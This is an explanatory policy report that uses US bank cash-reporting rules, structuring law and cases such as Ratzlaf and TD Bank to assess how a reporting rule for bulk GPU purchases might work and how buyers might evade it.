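# Bank cash-transaction reports and structuring as a model for flagging bulk GPU purchases

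## What is a report on bulk GPU purchases meant to reveal?

A seller would send a report on bulk GPU purchases to a government agency when a customer buys more than a set number of the chips used to train artificial intelligence. The idea is modeled on two reports that US banks file. Banks file a currency transaction report (CTR) when someone's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day, and a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know or suspect that a transaction is linked to crime or to evasion of the reporting rules. An agency that collects reports from many banks can notice that the same person made twenty deposits, even if each teller saw only one.

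A report on bulk GPU purchases would be meant to reveal when one party is gathering many GPUs through several purchases. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments might care. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few firms can make the advanced ones. More computing power also tends to produce more capable models. A government that knows who holds the chips can therefore learn a good deal about who could build a powerful, and perhaps dangerous, system.

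### GPUs, FLOP and clusters

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing an image takes many simple calculations at the same time, and so does training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012, and chip makers now sell versions built for data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. These are the chips relevant to a reporting rule, which would have little reason to cover the graphics card in a gaming computer.

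A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train (cited in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). An H100 GPU can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, so a single H100 would need more than 650 years at that rate. In practice, GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 percent of their peak speed, finishing in 100 days takes about 6,000 of them. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, above which California's SB 53 places duties on developers, takes nearly 30,000.

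Those thousands of GPUs must exchange results throughout training, not just at the end. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model in small steps, and each step starts from the result of the last. In a common arrangement, each GPU calculates an adjustment from its own portion of the data, and the GPUs must combine their adjustments before any of them can continue. Because this exchange happens so often, modern data centers link their machines at 400 gigabits per second or more. A cluster is a set of GPUs connected so that they can work on one job. Developers prefer to keep a cluster in one place, partly for the fast connections and partly, as Rahman notes, because one team can then maintain all of it.

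### From the chip maker to the buyer

Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*). It usually sells to partner companies such as Supermicro rather than to the people who will run the chips. The partners assemble the chips into servers, which go to AI developers and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers.

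Servers are a convenient unit for measuring orders. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* describes sellers in China offering servers, each with eight high-end chips, for around $300,000. At that price, the 6,000 GPUs in the example above would fill 750 servers and cost about $225 million.

Suppose a buyer orders 25 eight-GPU servers from each of 30 resellers. Each reseller sees a good but unremarkable order for 200 GPUs. The distributors above them see resellers restocking, the server makers see demand from distributors, and Nvidia sees demand from server makers. All of these firms can keep honest, complete books and still not know that one customer now owns 6,000 GPUs. If the buyer uses a different company name for each order, even comparing all 30 resellers' books would not establish that the orders came from the same customer.

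Some buyers are much easier to see. Grunewald and Fist note that large orders often involve a negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia is likely to be involved when a company openly asks for 10,000 GPUs. But this exposes only buyers who aren't trying to hide. Chip companies know much less about buyers further down the chain. The Decoder, in its account of a *New York Times* investigation, reported that Nvidia and other US companies say they comply with the export rules but cannot control their entire distribution chain. They also have no strong reason to find out more. Criminal liability under US export law requires a willful violation, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards a company for knowing as little as possible about who ends up with its chips.

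Resale adds another gap, because the seller's records still name the first buyer after someone else owns the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that governments closely track resales of H100s as well as their first sale.

Sales records also omit anyone who rents GPUs. Most AI development runs over the internet on chips owned by other companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a company rents 6,000 GPUs for three months, a purchase report would name the cloud provider that bought them.

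### What could go unnoticed

If every large training run needed one large building, a purchase report would add little. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty and its verification. It also needs special electrical infrastructure, such as large transmission lines, and gives off heat that sensors can detect. Rahman goes further, saying that nobody can hide a data center of the size leading developers use, because satellite images and power-grid monitoring will reveal it.

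Low-communication training weakens that assurance by letting GPUs in separate places train one model while exchanging data only occasionally. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. Compressing the data further could in theory bring the necessary connection below 100 megabits per second, which is ordinary household internet speed and thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center. A developer could then spread GPUs over many small sites, none of which draws enough power to stand out. Rahman's simulations suggest that such a network could get past some legal thresholds for training, though with a marked loss of efficiency. Even an inspector who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

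Rahman's evader is hypothetical: a well-funded developer who keeps each site below the size at which it must register and does not declare the model. But there is evidence of unrecorded accumulation in chip smuggling. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is very wide because they had to extrapolate from a small number of known cases, which suggests that little is recorded.

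Purchase records could help a regulator find scattered GPUs, which may never share a building or a power line but still had to be bought by someone. Under the treaty proposal, inspectors would obtain several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, on the reasoning that even a secret government program probably got its chips through traceable channels at some stage. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states limit the scattering itself by restricting direct sales to small buyers and steering them toward cloud access, so that the hardware stays in a small number of large data centers. That would make records easier to keep, but it would also stop a university or a small company from owning its own machines, which is much more intrusive than asking a seller to file a form.

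### The nearest existing proposals

Sastry and colleagues make the broadest proposal for reporting sales, an international AI chip registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip to a ledger, which auditors would check for missing chips. Ideally each chip would carry a physical identifier from the factory, although how to add one cheaply and without harming the chip is still an open question. They doubt that evaders could avoid the registry by making their own chips, because a factory close to the state of the art is so hard to build. In principle, then, a chip's record could begin when it is made, whereas a bank has no such starting point for tracking a banknote.

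Sastry and colleagues offer the idea only as an illustration. They say that they disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms are desirable, and they ask how an oppressive government might misuse the ledger. They suggest limiting the intrusion by tracking only particular chips or particular volumes, which amounts to a reporting threshold. They also note that governments already track many economic transactions, and in a footnote they give the example of cash reporting on Form 8300, which a US business must file when it receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or in related ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar registry, with chip makers and suppliers reporting production volumes and sales records to an international body.

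Grunewald and Fist offer a more concrete proposal, a draft rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. It would require a report when more than 100 controlled items change ownership or location over any three-month period. The owner before the transfer would file the report, giving each item's serial number and the new owner's name and address. Because the rule is meant to catch smuggling, it applies only when a foreign party or location is involved, so it would not cover a buyer who accumulated GPUs entirely within the United States. The draft is also somewhat unclear about buyers who use several sellers. If the threshold applies separately to each seller, which can count only its own transfers, a buyer could acquire 900 items by taking 90 from each of ten sellers without triggering a report.

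Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow most directly from banking, but their proposal concerns rented computing. Banks use "know your customer" to mean checking who a client really is. Cloud providers would check any customer whose use approached a threshold measured in FLOP, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4. They would verify the company and the people who ultimately own it, keep records, and report to the government any customers who matched a high-risk profile. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much computing a customer has used without looking at the customer's data.

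The proposal starts with the cloud because a provider can cut off access to a rented GPU at any moment, whereas an exported chip stays abroad, where its new owner can combine it with others out of sight. According to the proposal, hardware sellers could be added later, but this would probably need new legal authority. The proposal also addresses structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid a report, usually by splitting them. A customer could do this by breaking a large training project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. The main answer proposed is for providers to share information with one another, which US antitrust law may restrict.

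Under a third approach, the holder of the GPUs reports them. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) summarizes BIS's proposal to carry out the order through quarterly reports. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or on the order of 100,000 H100s. The order counted only computing power within a single data center, so a buyer with the same GPUs spread across fifty sites would have had nothing to report.

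No published proposal appears to call for a CTR on GPU sales, meaning a report triggered by a fixed limit that applies to domestic and foreign buyers alike. The comparison with banking therefore tests a possible design, and there is no bill or draft rule whose details could settle the hard questions.

### Two predictions

Ideally, reports would reveal who is accumulating large numbers of GPUs. This may be feasible because GPUs are expensive, sellers already keep invoices, and the quantities that matter are far above what an ordinary customer needs. Egan and Heim expect most cloud customers to fall either well below or well above the threshold. If GPU purchases followed the same pattern, a reporting threshold set between the two groups would flag the large buyers and few others.

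But that expectation rests partly on developers wanting one large, tightly connected cluster and on customers having no reason to look small. Low-communication training makes such a cluster less necessary, and a published reporting threshold gives customers a reason to keep each purchase small. The rival prediction is that a threshold for each sale would mainly lead buyers to evade it, either by placing orders just below it with many sellers or by using straw buyers, who buy in their own names for someone who stays hidden. The agency would then receive many reports on cloud companies and universities, while the buyer it had hoped to find would appear in sellers' records as a few dozen ordinary customers.

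## Which cash transactions must a bank report?

Whether someone can stay below a reporting threshold depends on what the rule counts as one transaction, over what period, and at how many firms. US law specifies this for cash in some detail, and the government has added to the rules several times because people were keeping their transactions under the limit.

Banks must generally report cash transactions above $10,000, although a House committee has advanced a bill to raise the threshold to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). The threshold dates from 1972, when the Treasury set it after public comment. Congress had passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, as criminals were increasingly using banks, and the Act lets the Treasury decide which cash transactions financial institutions must report. This history comes from the Ninth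 Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on a recent attempt to lower the threshold in one region.

Like banks, credit unions, securities brokers and casinos must file reports, as must money services businesses, which cash checks, exchange currency, sell money orders or send money abroad. "Cash" means US or foreign coins and paper money. If a customer cashes a check, the relevant amount is the cash the customer receives, not the amount written on the check.

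### How a bank files a CTR

Suppose a restaurant employee deposits $12,000 in cash from the weekend's takings. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what the bank does next. It first determines that it must file a report, often because its software produces an alert. It then verifies the identity of the employee, known in the rules as the conductor of the transaction, and records details of the restaurant, the beneficiary on whose behalf she is acting. Finally, it files the report electronically with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, normally within 15 days.

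The form has 57 fields. A bank must supply the name, address and identification number of each person involved. It can leave other fields blank, such as occupation, gender and industry code, but FinCEN expects banks to complete them if they have the information. One report can list up to 999 people and 999 locations.

The bank accepts the restaurant's deposit as usual, and filing a CTR does not accuse the restaurant of wrongdoing. The report goes into a FinCEN database that federal, state and local agencies can search after signing an agreement. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the data and combine them with their own files.

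An investigator can use the database to connect reports from different banks, but deposits of $10,000 or less generally enter it only if a single institution has added them together and found that they total more than $10,000.

### When two deposits count as one

The Treasury introduced an aggregation rule in 1987 in response to structuring. A financial institution must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It must total cash in and cash out separately, and count transactions at all its branches and through other channels such as ATMs.

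Suppose a customer splits $11,000 into $6,000 and $5,000. The results below assume that each bank knows whose money it is handling.

| What the customer does | CTR? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits both amounts at one bank on Monday, at one branch or two | Yes, for $11,000 | The bank must add up the day's deposits across its branches |
| Deposits $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at another on Monday | No | Each bank counts only the cash it handles itself |
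| Deposits $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday at one bank | No | The total starts again each business day |
| Deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 at one bank on Monday | No | The bank does not add deposits to withdrawals |

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for money services businesses near the Mexican border, gives the example of a person who exchanges $5,000 at one of a business's locations and $6,000 at another on the same day. The business must report the combined $11,000.

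The rule depends heavily on what the bank knows. A bank can fairly easily identify the beneficiary from the account number. If two employees pay $6,000 and $5,000 into the restaurant's account, the bank can add the deposits together without knowing who either employee is. In some circumstances, it can leave the depositors' names off the form and tick a box marked "aggregate transactions."

It is harder to add up transactions by conductor, the person who carries them out. If a courier pays $6,000 into one customer's account and $5,000 into another's on the same day, the bank must report the $11,000 total only if it knows that the same person made both deposits. GAO found that banks disagree about how much they must do to find this out. Some identify the person behind every cash transaction. One large bank does so from $500, so it often collects details that never lead to a report. Three other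 large banks do not collect a conductor's details for transactions below $10,000. The same courier could trigger a CTR at one bank and go unnoticed at another, with both banks believing that they had followed the rule.

Adding up more transactions does not always produce a more useful report. One large bank described CTRs with more than 750 parties and said it splits these reports by region to fit all the details. Officials at two federal bodies told GAO that such large reports may combine unrelated transactions, making the money difficult to trace.

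A GPU seller could easily copy the part of this rule that covers the beneficiary, as long as the buyer placed every order under one name. But an exact copy of the bank rule would restart the count each day.

### Exemptions that banks seldom use

Many CTRs concern businesses that handle a lot of cash for ordinary reasons. In 1994, Congress told the Treasury to create exemptions to reduce the number of reports, and the Treasury did so in 1997 and 1998. Only banks and other deposit-taking institutions can use these exemptions.

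A bank can exempt another US bank or a government agency without filing anything. To exempt a company listed on a major stock exchange, it must file a one-time form and check every year that the company still qualifies. The same form and yearly check apply to an unlisted business, which qualifies only if it earns no more than half its gross revenue from certain activities, including gaming, car sales and money transmission. A bank can also exempt firms that frequently withdraw more than $10,000 to pay their employees in cash.

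A bank that wants to exempt a grocery store that also sells lottery tickets and wires money abroad has to work out what share of the store's revenue comes from these sidelines and keep checking whether it grows. Filing a CTR is much simpler. Large and regional banks told GAO that they make little use of exemptions because these take more time, cost more and carry a greater compliance risk than the reports. A bank that wrongly exempts a customer has failed to file required reports, whereas filing an unnecessary report breaks no rule. Many smaller banks said that few of their business customers qualified for exemption. Only about 6,000 companies are listed on the two main US exchanges, compared with nearly 11 million business customers identified in CTRs in fiscal year 2023.

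A GPU rule would face the same problem if it exempted large cloud companies, whose purchases are already widely known. Sellers would probably keep filing reports unless claiming the exemption took less work.

### Reports that depend on suspicion

A bank files a CTR without forming an opinion about the customer, whereas a SAR, which Congress authorized in 1992, depends mostly on such an opinion. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, an institution must file a SAR if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction or pattern of transactions involves money from crime, or that the customer is trying to disguise where the money came from or evade the reporting rules, for example by structuring. The same standard applies to transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, if the institution can find no reasonable explanation after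 looking at the facts. Banks must also report transactions that use the bank to facilitate a crime.

Minimum amounts apply here too, but they are lower, and an institution can add transactions together to reach them. The minimum is usually $5,000 for a bank and $2,000 for a money services business. A bank's minimum can vary with the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gives a range from no minimum, when the bank suspects its own insiders, to $25,000.

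The "reason to suspect" standard is easier to meet than the aggregation rule's, which requires the institution to have knowledge. A bank is not excused because its staff suspected nothing if the facts they had should have made them suspicious. In the example above, the customer who deposited $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday avoided a CTR. If he does this every week and has no business that would explain it, the bank may well have to file a SAR.

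The customer who used two banks is harder to catch. Each bank sees only one deposit, which meets the $5,000 minimum but isn't odd in itself. A teller might notice something else, such as a remark about the limit or a customer reading instructions from a phone. Otherwise, neither bank has reason to suspect a pattern, because it appears only when their records are combined.

Federal law forbids a bank and its employees from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it as suspicious. A warning would give the customer time to move the money or change methods. Secrecy matters much less for a CTR, since the $10,000 limit is public and a customer can usually guess why the teller is asking for identification.

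The two kinds of report therefore fail in different ways. Software can apply most of the CTR rule, and every institution should in principle reach the same result, but anyone can look up the limit and plan around it. Customers can't be sure what will prompt a SAR, but the institution needs staff who know what normal business looks like, and two careful employees may disagree about the same deposit. The restaurant's $12,000 produces a CTR every week even though no one suspects anything. A student with no known income who deposits $4,000 on three successive days produces no CTR, and FinCEN receives a report only if someone at the bank finds the deposits suspicious.

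### Form 8300: a reporting duty for shops

Form 8300, the report on cash receipts above $10,000, is a closer precedent for GPU resellers than bank reports are, because a reseller may lack a bank's compliance department and long customer relationships. The reporting requirement applies to car dealers, jewelers, boat sellers and anyone else in business. According to the IRS, they must count a buyer's related transactions together.

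Transactions between the same buyer and seller within 24 hours automatically count as related. Over a longer period, they are related if the business knows, or has reason to know, that they form a connected series. This rule is more demanding than the aggregation rule for banks, which covers only a single day and requires actual knowledge.

A dealer who is paid in cash installments must add up the payments received within a year of the first one, and must file a report within 15 days once the total exceeds $10,000. For example, if a customer buys a motorcycle with cash payments of $4,000 in January, $4,000 in March and $3,000 in June, the June payment brings the total to $11,000 and the dealer then has 15 days to file. After that, a new count begins, and the dealer must file again if further payments exceed $10,000 within 12 months. Unlike a bank that files a SAR, the dealer must also notify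 the customer in writing by the end of the following January.

The one-year period applies to each deal separately. If a customer buys a $6,000 motorcycle in January and another in June, the dealer does not have to report the purchases unless it has reason to think they are connected. The dealer also does not have to ask what the customer bought elsewhere. A GPU rule modeled on the installment provision would cover a buyer who paid for one large order in stages, but might miss one who placed a new small order every month.

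Form 8300 already applies to GPU sellers in the United States, but it probably captures very few bulk GPU purchases. A reseller who accepted $300,000 in banknotes for a server would have to file the form. But a company that orders 25 servers would normally pay by bank transfer, which does not count as cash, however large the sum. Cashier's checks and money orders of $10,000 or less do count in some retail sales, such as cars and jewelry. The form is a useful precedent because it shows that the government can require ordinary shops to report transactions. A rule for GPUs would have to be based on the quantity of goods sold instead of the amount of cash received.

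### A much lower threshold near the southwest border

In 1988, Congress gave the Treasury a faster way to deal with people who kept their cash transactions below $10,000. Besides making general rules, the Treasury may now issue a geographic targeting order, which requires businesses in a particular area to file extra reports for up to 180 days and can be renewed. Businesses may not disclose such an order unless the Treasury permits it. The Treasury explained in 1989 that the orders were secret because criminals who learned where the stricter rules applied would go to a branch that the order did not cover.

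FinCEN published its March 2025 border order, which required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to file a CTR for cash transactions above $200. More than a million people lived in the covered ZIP codes, some of which were surrounded by ZIP codes the order did not cover.

One of the businesses was Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop that cashes paychecks and sends money transfers. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a CTR. Under the order, at least 99 percent of its transactions became reportable. The owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the forms would add at least 14 hours of work a day, in a shop that usually has one person on duty. During the week the order was in effect there, she lost 50 to 60 percent of the customers she explained it to. Some said they would go to shops in other ZIP codes, and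 one said a shop outside the area had already called to invite him over. At least one competitor not covered by the order was a five-minute drive away.

These figures come from a business owner who was suing to stop the order and had an interest in showing harm. However, another San Diego business reported the same loss, and businesses in Texas reported similar ones. Many of the lost customers were people without bank accounts who feared that giving their details would put them on a list of criminals. The episode suggests that customers will quickly change sellers when one must report and a nearby competitor need not, whether or not they have something to hide.

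A district court blocked enforcement of FinCEN's border order in southern California, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in July 2026. The 1988 law lets FinCEN act by "order," which in administrative law generally means a decision about particular parties based on facts about them. FinCEN had instead set a policy for every money services business in the area. The court held that this was probably a rule, which would have required public notice and comment, and that FinCEN had probably acted unlawfully by not considering the cost of compliance. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the businesses had not adequately shown irreparable harm. The ruling is preliminary and protects only businesses in southern California, but Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Injunction Against FinCEN Border GTO*, a legal analysis, notes that the court's reasoning also casts doubt on FinCEN's later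 orders.

By then FinCEN had replaced the original order twice. It raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025 and kept it there in the March 2026 renewal, which added counties in Arizona and New Mexico. Businesses protected by court orders remained exempt.

Another weakness of the renewal was that FinCEN lowered the reporting threshold but kept the total at which businesses must add transactions together at $10,000. Its guidance gives the example of a customer who cashes a $950 check and exchanges $950 of foreign currency in one visit. No CTR is due, although the customer has handled $1,900 in cash and the business may process both transactions as a single sale. Doing this deliberately to avoid a report would be a crime, and FinCEN encouraged businesses to file a SAR if they noticed it. A GPU rule could have the same gap if it set a low limit for each sale and left the aggregation rule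 for later.

FinCEN replaced the March order when it expired on September 2, 2026. The new order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 and keeps the $1,000 threshold. It covers ZIP codes in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties, but no longer covers any part of California or Arizona, which are in the Ninth Circuit. When it announced the order, FinCEN said the reports would help investigators develop leads on drug trafficking and money laundering, but gave no reason for leaving out the two states. The law firm that represents Gomez sees the change as a retreat after the court's decision. According to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), courts in San Antonio and El Paso had also halted the reporting requirement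 for the businesses that sued there, and a separate Texas challenge was before the Fifth Circuit in early September.

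## How do people avoid cash reports, and how has the law answered?

Suppose a man has $27,000 in cash and doesn't want any bank to file a CTR on it. The aggregation rule covers only one bank and one business day, so he could deposit $9,000 at one bank on each of three days, or at each of three banks on the same day. He could also give $9,000 to each of three friends, who buy cashier's checks in their own names. A bank backs a cashier's check with its own funds, so the person who receives one can treat it almost like cash. A bank that sells to all three friends must add up their purchases only if it knows they are acting for him.

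Structuring takes these three forms: splitting over days, over institutions and over people. Customers often combine them.

### A crime that depends on purpose

The regulations define structuring broadly. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a person structures by conducting or attempting one or more cash transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, alone or with others, for the purpose of evading the CTR rules. Only the purpose distinguishes this from ordinary banking. The transactions don't have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day, a requirement that would exclude most people who structure successfully.

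Splitting cash deposits to keep the bank from filing a report is a federal crime called structuring. A café owner who takes in $18,000 over a holiday weekend and deposits half on Tuesday and half on Wednesday commits this crime if she wants to avoid the report, but not if she only thinks it unsafe to carry so much cash at once. A café that takes in $9,000 every day and deposits it every evening is not structuring, even though each deposit is close to the reporting limit.

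The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in 1986 when splitting a cash transaction is illegal, in a passage that appears in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on structuring. The committee gave the example of a person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days. He is liable if he specifically intends to prevent a currency transaction report (CTR), but not if he splits the purchase for any other reason. The committee added that splitting $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be an offense, because a bank would not have had to report the full $2,000.

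Today the government must prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, lists these three elements. Investigators can see the transactions on a bank statement, but they usually have to infer the knowledge and the intent.

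### Open splitting and the 1986 offense

In the early 1980s, no law specifically prohibited a customer from splitting cash into amounts below the reporting limit to avoid a report. Only the financial institution had a duty to file. The Treasury could have required customers to file as well but chose not to.

Prosecutors tried more general laws instead, mainly one against concealing facts from a federal agency and another against causing someone else to commit an offense. They used the concealment law against Tobon-Builes, whom they accused of hiding about $185,200 by buying some 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, under various names, some of them false. A federal appeals court accepted their theory in 1983. But two other appeals courts rejected similar prosecutions in 1985 and 1986, and the *Tobon-Builes* court itself took a narrower view in a later case. Some judges reasoned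 that the law did not require customers to refrain from structuring.

Congress responded in October 1986 with a new offense, section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. It took effect on January 27, 1987, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a page from its manual for prosecutors. The section prohibits three acts when a person does them to evade a CTR:

- causing a bank not to file a report that it should have filed;
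- causing a bank to file a report with an important omission or false statement;
- structuring a transaction, helping someone else to do so, or attempting either.

Structuring carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

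The new offense complemented the 1987 aggregation rule, because a customer who spread cash widely enough that the bank did not add it together could now go to prison. A GPU rule that placed duties only on sellers would leave buyers in roughly the same position as bank customers before 1987, free to split their orders as long as they did not lie.

### Waldemar Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

One evening in October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at the High Sierra, a casino in Reno, Nevada. He had a week to pay, and on the due date he returned with $100,000 in cash and told the staff that he did not want a written report of the payment. A casino official explained that they had to report any cash transaction above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's check for the full debt without reporting it. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby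 banks.

Ratzlaf learned that the banks also had to report large cash transactions. So he, his wife and the casino employee went from bank to bank, buying cashier's checks for $9,500 each. At some banks the couple asked for two checks, one for each of them, but canceled when the staff said they would have to file a report. Those banks were adding up the couple's transactions as they should, but the Ratzlafs could avoid a report just by going to another bank.

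He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way, which works out to eight checks from eight banks. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more checks, and he and his wife bought another five over a week, so by then he had used all three forms of structuring.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf, and the judge imposed a fine and a prison sentence. The government did not claim that the cash came from crime. Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but he argued on appeal that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal.

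His argument depended on the word "willfully." Section 5324 defined the offense, but a separate section set the punishment, and it applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. In January 1994, the Supreme Court agreed with Ratzlaf, five to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "willfully" would add nothing if a purpose of evading reports were enough. Appeals courts had also read the word, as applied to neighboring reporting duties, to require that a person knew the law and meant to disobey it.

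Ginsburg also rejected the government's claim that ordinary people do not structure innocently. She gave the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks CTRs make a tax audit more likely. Another person might fear that the bank's reports could lead to a burglary, or want to hide his wealth from a former spouse. On the government's reading, all of them would have committed a felony. Yet as early as 1873, the Court had noted that a man could lawfully avoid an 1862 tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10.

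Banks did not have to warn customers that structuring was illegal. The Treasury proposed in 1988 that banks tell cash customers about the ban, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. A customer such as Ratzlaf could therefore hear about the report from every teller without being told that structuring was an offense.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. He argued that people who structure already know the government is interested in large amounts of cash, because otherwise they would have no reason to split them. Blackmun also thought the comparison with taxes was weak. A tax can still work despite some lawful avoidance, but a person who evades a CTR deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. He predicted that prosecutions would become difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg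 answered that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from his conduct.

Blackmun's prediction was closer to what happened over the next few months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, agents had generally not gathered evidence of whether defendants knew structuring was illegal, because they had not needed it. Many pending prosecutions collapsed. Courts also applied the decision to old cases, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions.

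Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring effective September 23, 1994, about eight months after the decision. Since then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting rules. Ratzlaf's defense would fail today, but the statute also gives no defense to the business owner with her $9,500 deposits.

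### Reports on customers who avoid reports

A criminal penalty may deter structuring, but it does not help the government detect it, because a customer who structures successfully triggers no CTR. The SARs that Congress authorized in 1992 partly fill this gap, since a bank must report a customer it has reason to suspect of structuring. The customer may therefore avoid a CTR but cause a SAR without ever finding out.

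The duty covers attempted transactions as well as completed ones. If the Ratzlafs asked for two checks today and canceled when they heard about the report, the teller would have strong grounds for a SAR. Each bank that sold them only one check would know much less.

So a customer has reason to avoid appearing to split money. Using other people's names helps, and can even make splitting unnecessary.

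### Cash deposited in other people's accounts

Da Ying Sze, whom TD Bank employees knew as David, made little effort to stay below $10,000. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a single day. The bank filed CTRs on these deposits, but nearly all the reports named the wrong person.

The details come mainly from *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's charges against the bank's parent company. Between January 2018 and February 2021, Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through TD branches in five states. He had other people set up shell companies, which exist mostly on paper, and open accounts for them. He also used existing accounts that had not attracted suspicion. He deposited cash in these accounts and immediately moved it out by wire transfer or official bank check. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to handling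 more than $653 million in criminal proceeds, running an unlicensed money transmitting business and bribing bank employees.

On July 21, 2020, a surveillance camera photographed Sze making a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown New York. The account holder sat in the background and took no part. The bank should have named Sze as the conductor on the CTR, but it listed the shell companies and their nominal owners as conducting the transaction on their own behalf.

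Between June 2019 and February 2021, TD filed 564 CTRs with this error. They covered $412.9 million, an average of about $732,000 each. Only 20 of the CTRs on the network's accounts contained any sign of his involvement. An investigator who searched for his name would have missed nearly all of the deposits, and one who looked up the account holders would have found what seemed to be separate customers with a lot of cash.

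TD's written policy required staff to identify the person who physically made each transaction. But the bank's system pre-filled the form with the account holder's details, and employees regularly added nobody else. Sze also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing his transactions.

One of them was Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager who processed about 1,680 official checks worth more than $92 million for the network. Customers had paid for nearly all of them with cash deposits large enough to require a CTR. Aquino knew that Sze was making the deposits but never named him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*. Aquino accepted gift cards worth over $11,000, and in July 2026 a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

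SARs should have given the bank a second chance to identify Sze, because many employees could see that something was wrong. After the network bought more than $1 million in bank checks with cash in one day, one employee asked how that was not money laundering. "Oh it 100% is," a colleague replied. Some branch staff sent warnings to the compliance team, which was understaffed and had a backlog. From August 2020, the team told branches that they didn't need to send more warnings about certain customers, including this network, unless the unusual activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank found the activity acceptable.

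TD did eventually file SARs on the network. They left out Sze and covered only about 70 percent of the suspicious activity.

The bank's software was little help because TD had switched off its alerts for large cash activity by businesses in 2011, intending to adjust them, and did not restore them until late 2022. The disabled alerts would have gone off 271 times on the network's business accounts. In 2020, the official in charge of compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act also received regular analyses that showed some of these accounts as extreme outliers. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them closely because she assumed that other executives were getting them too.

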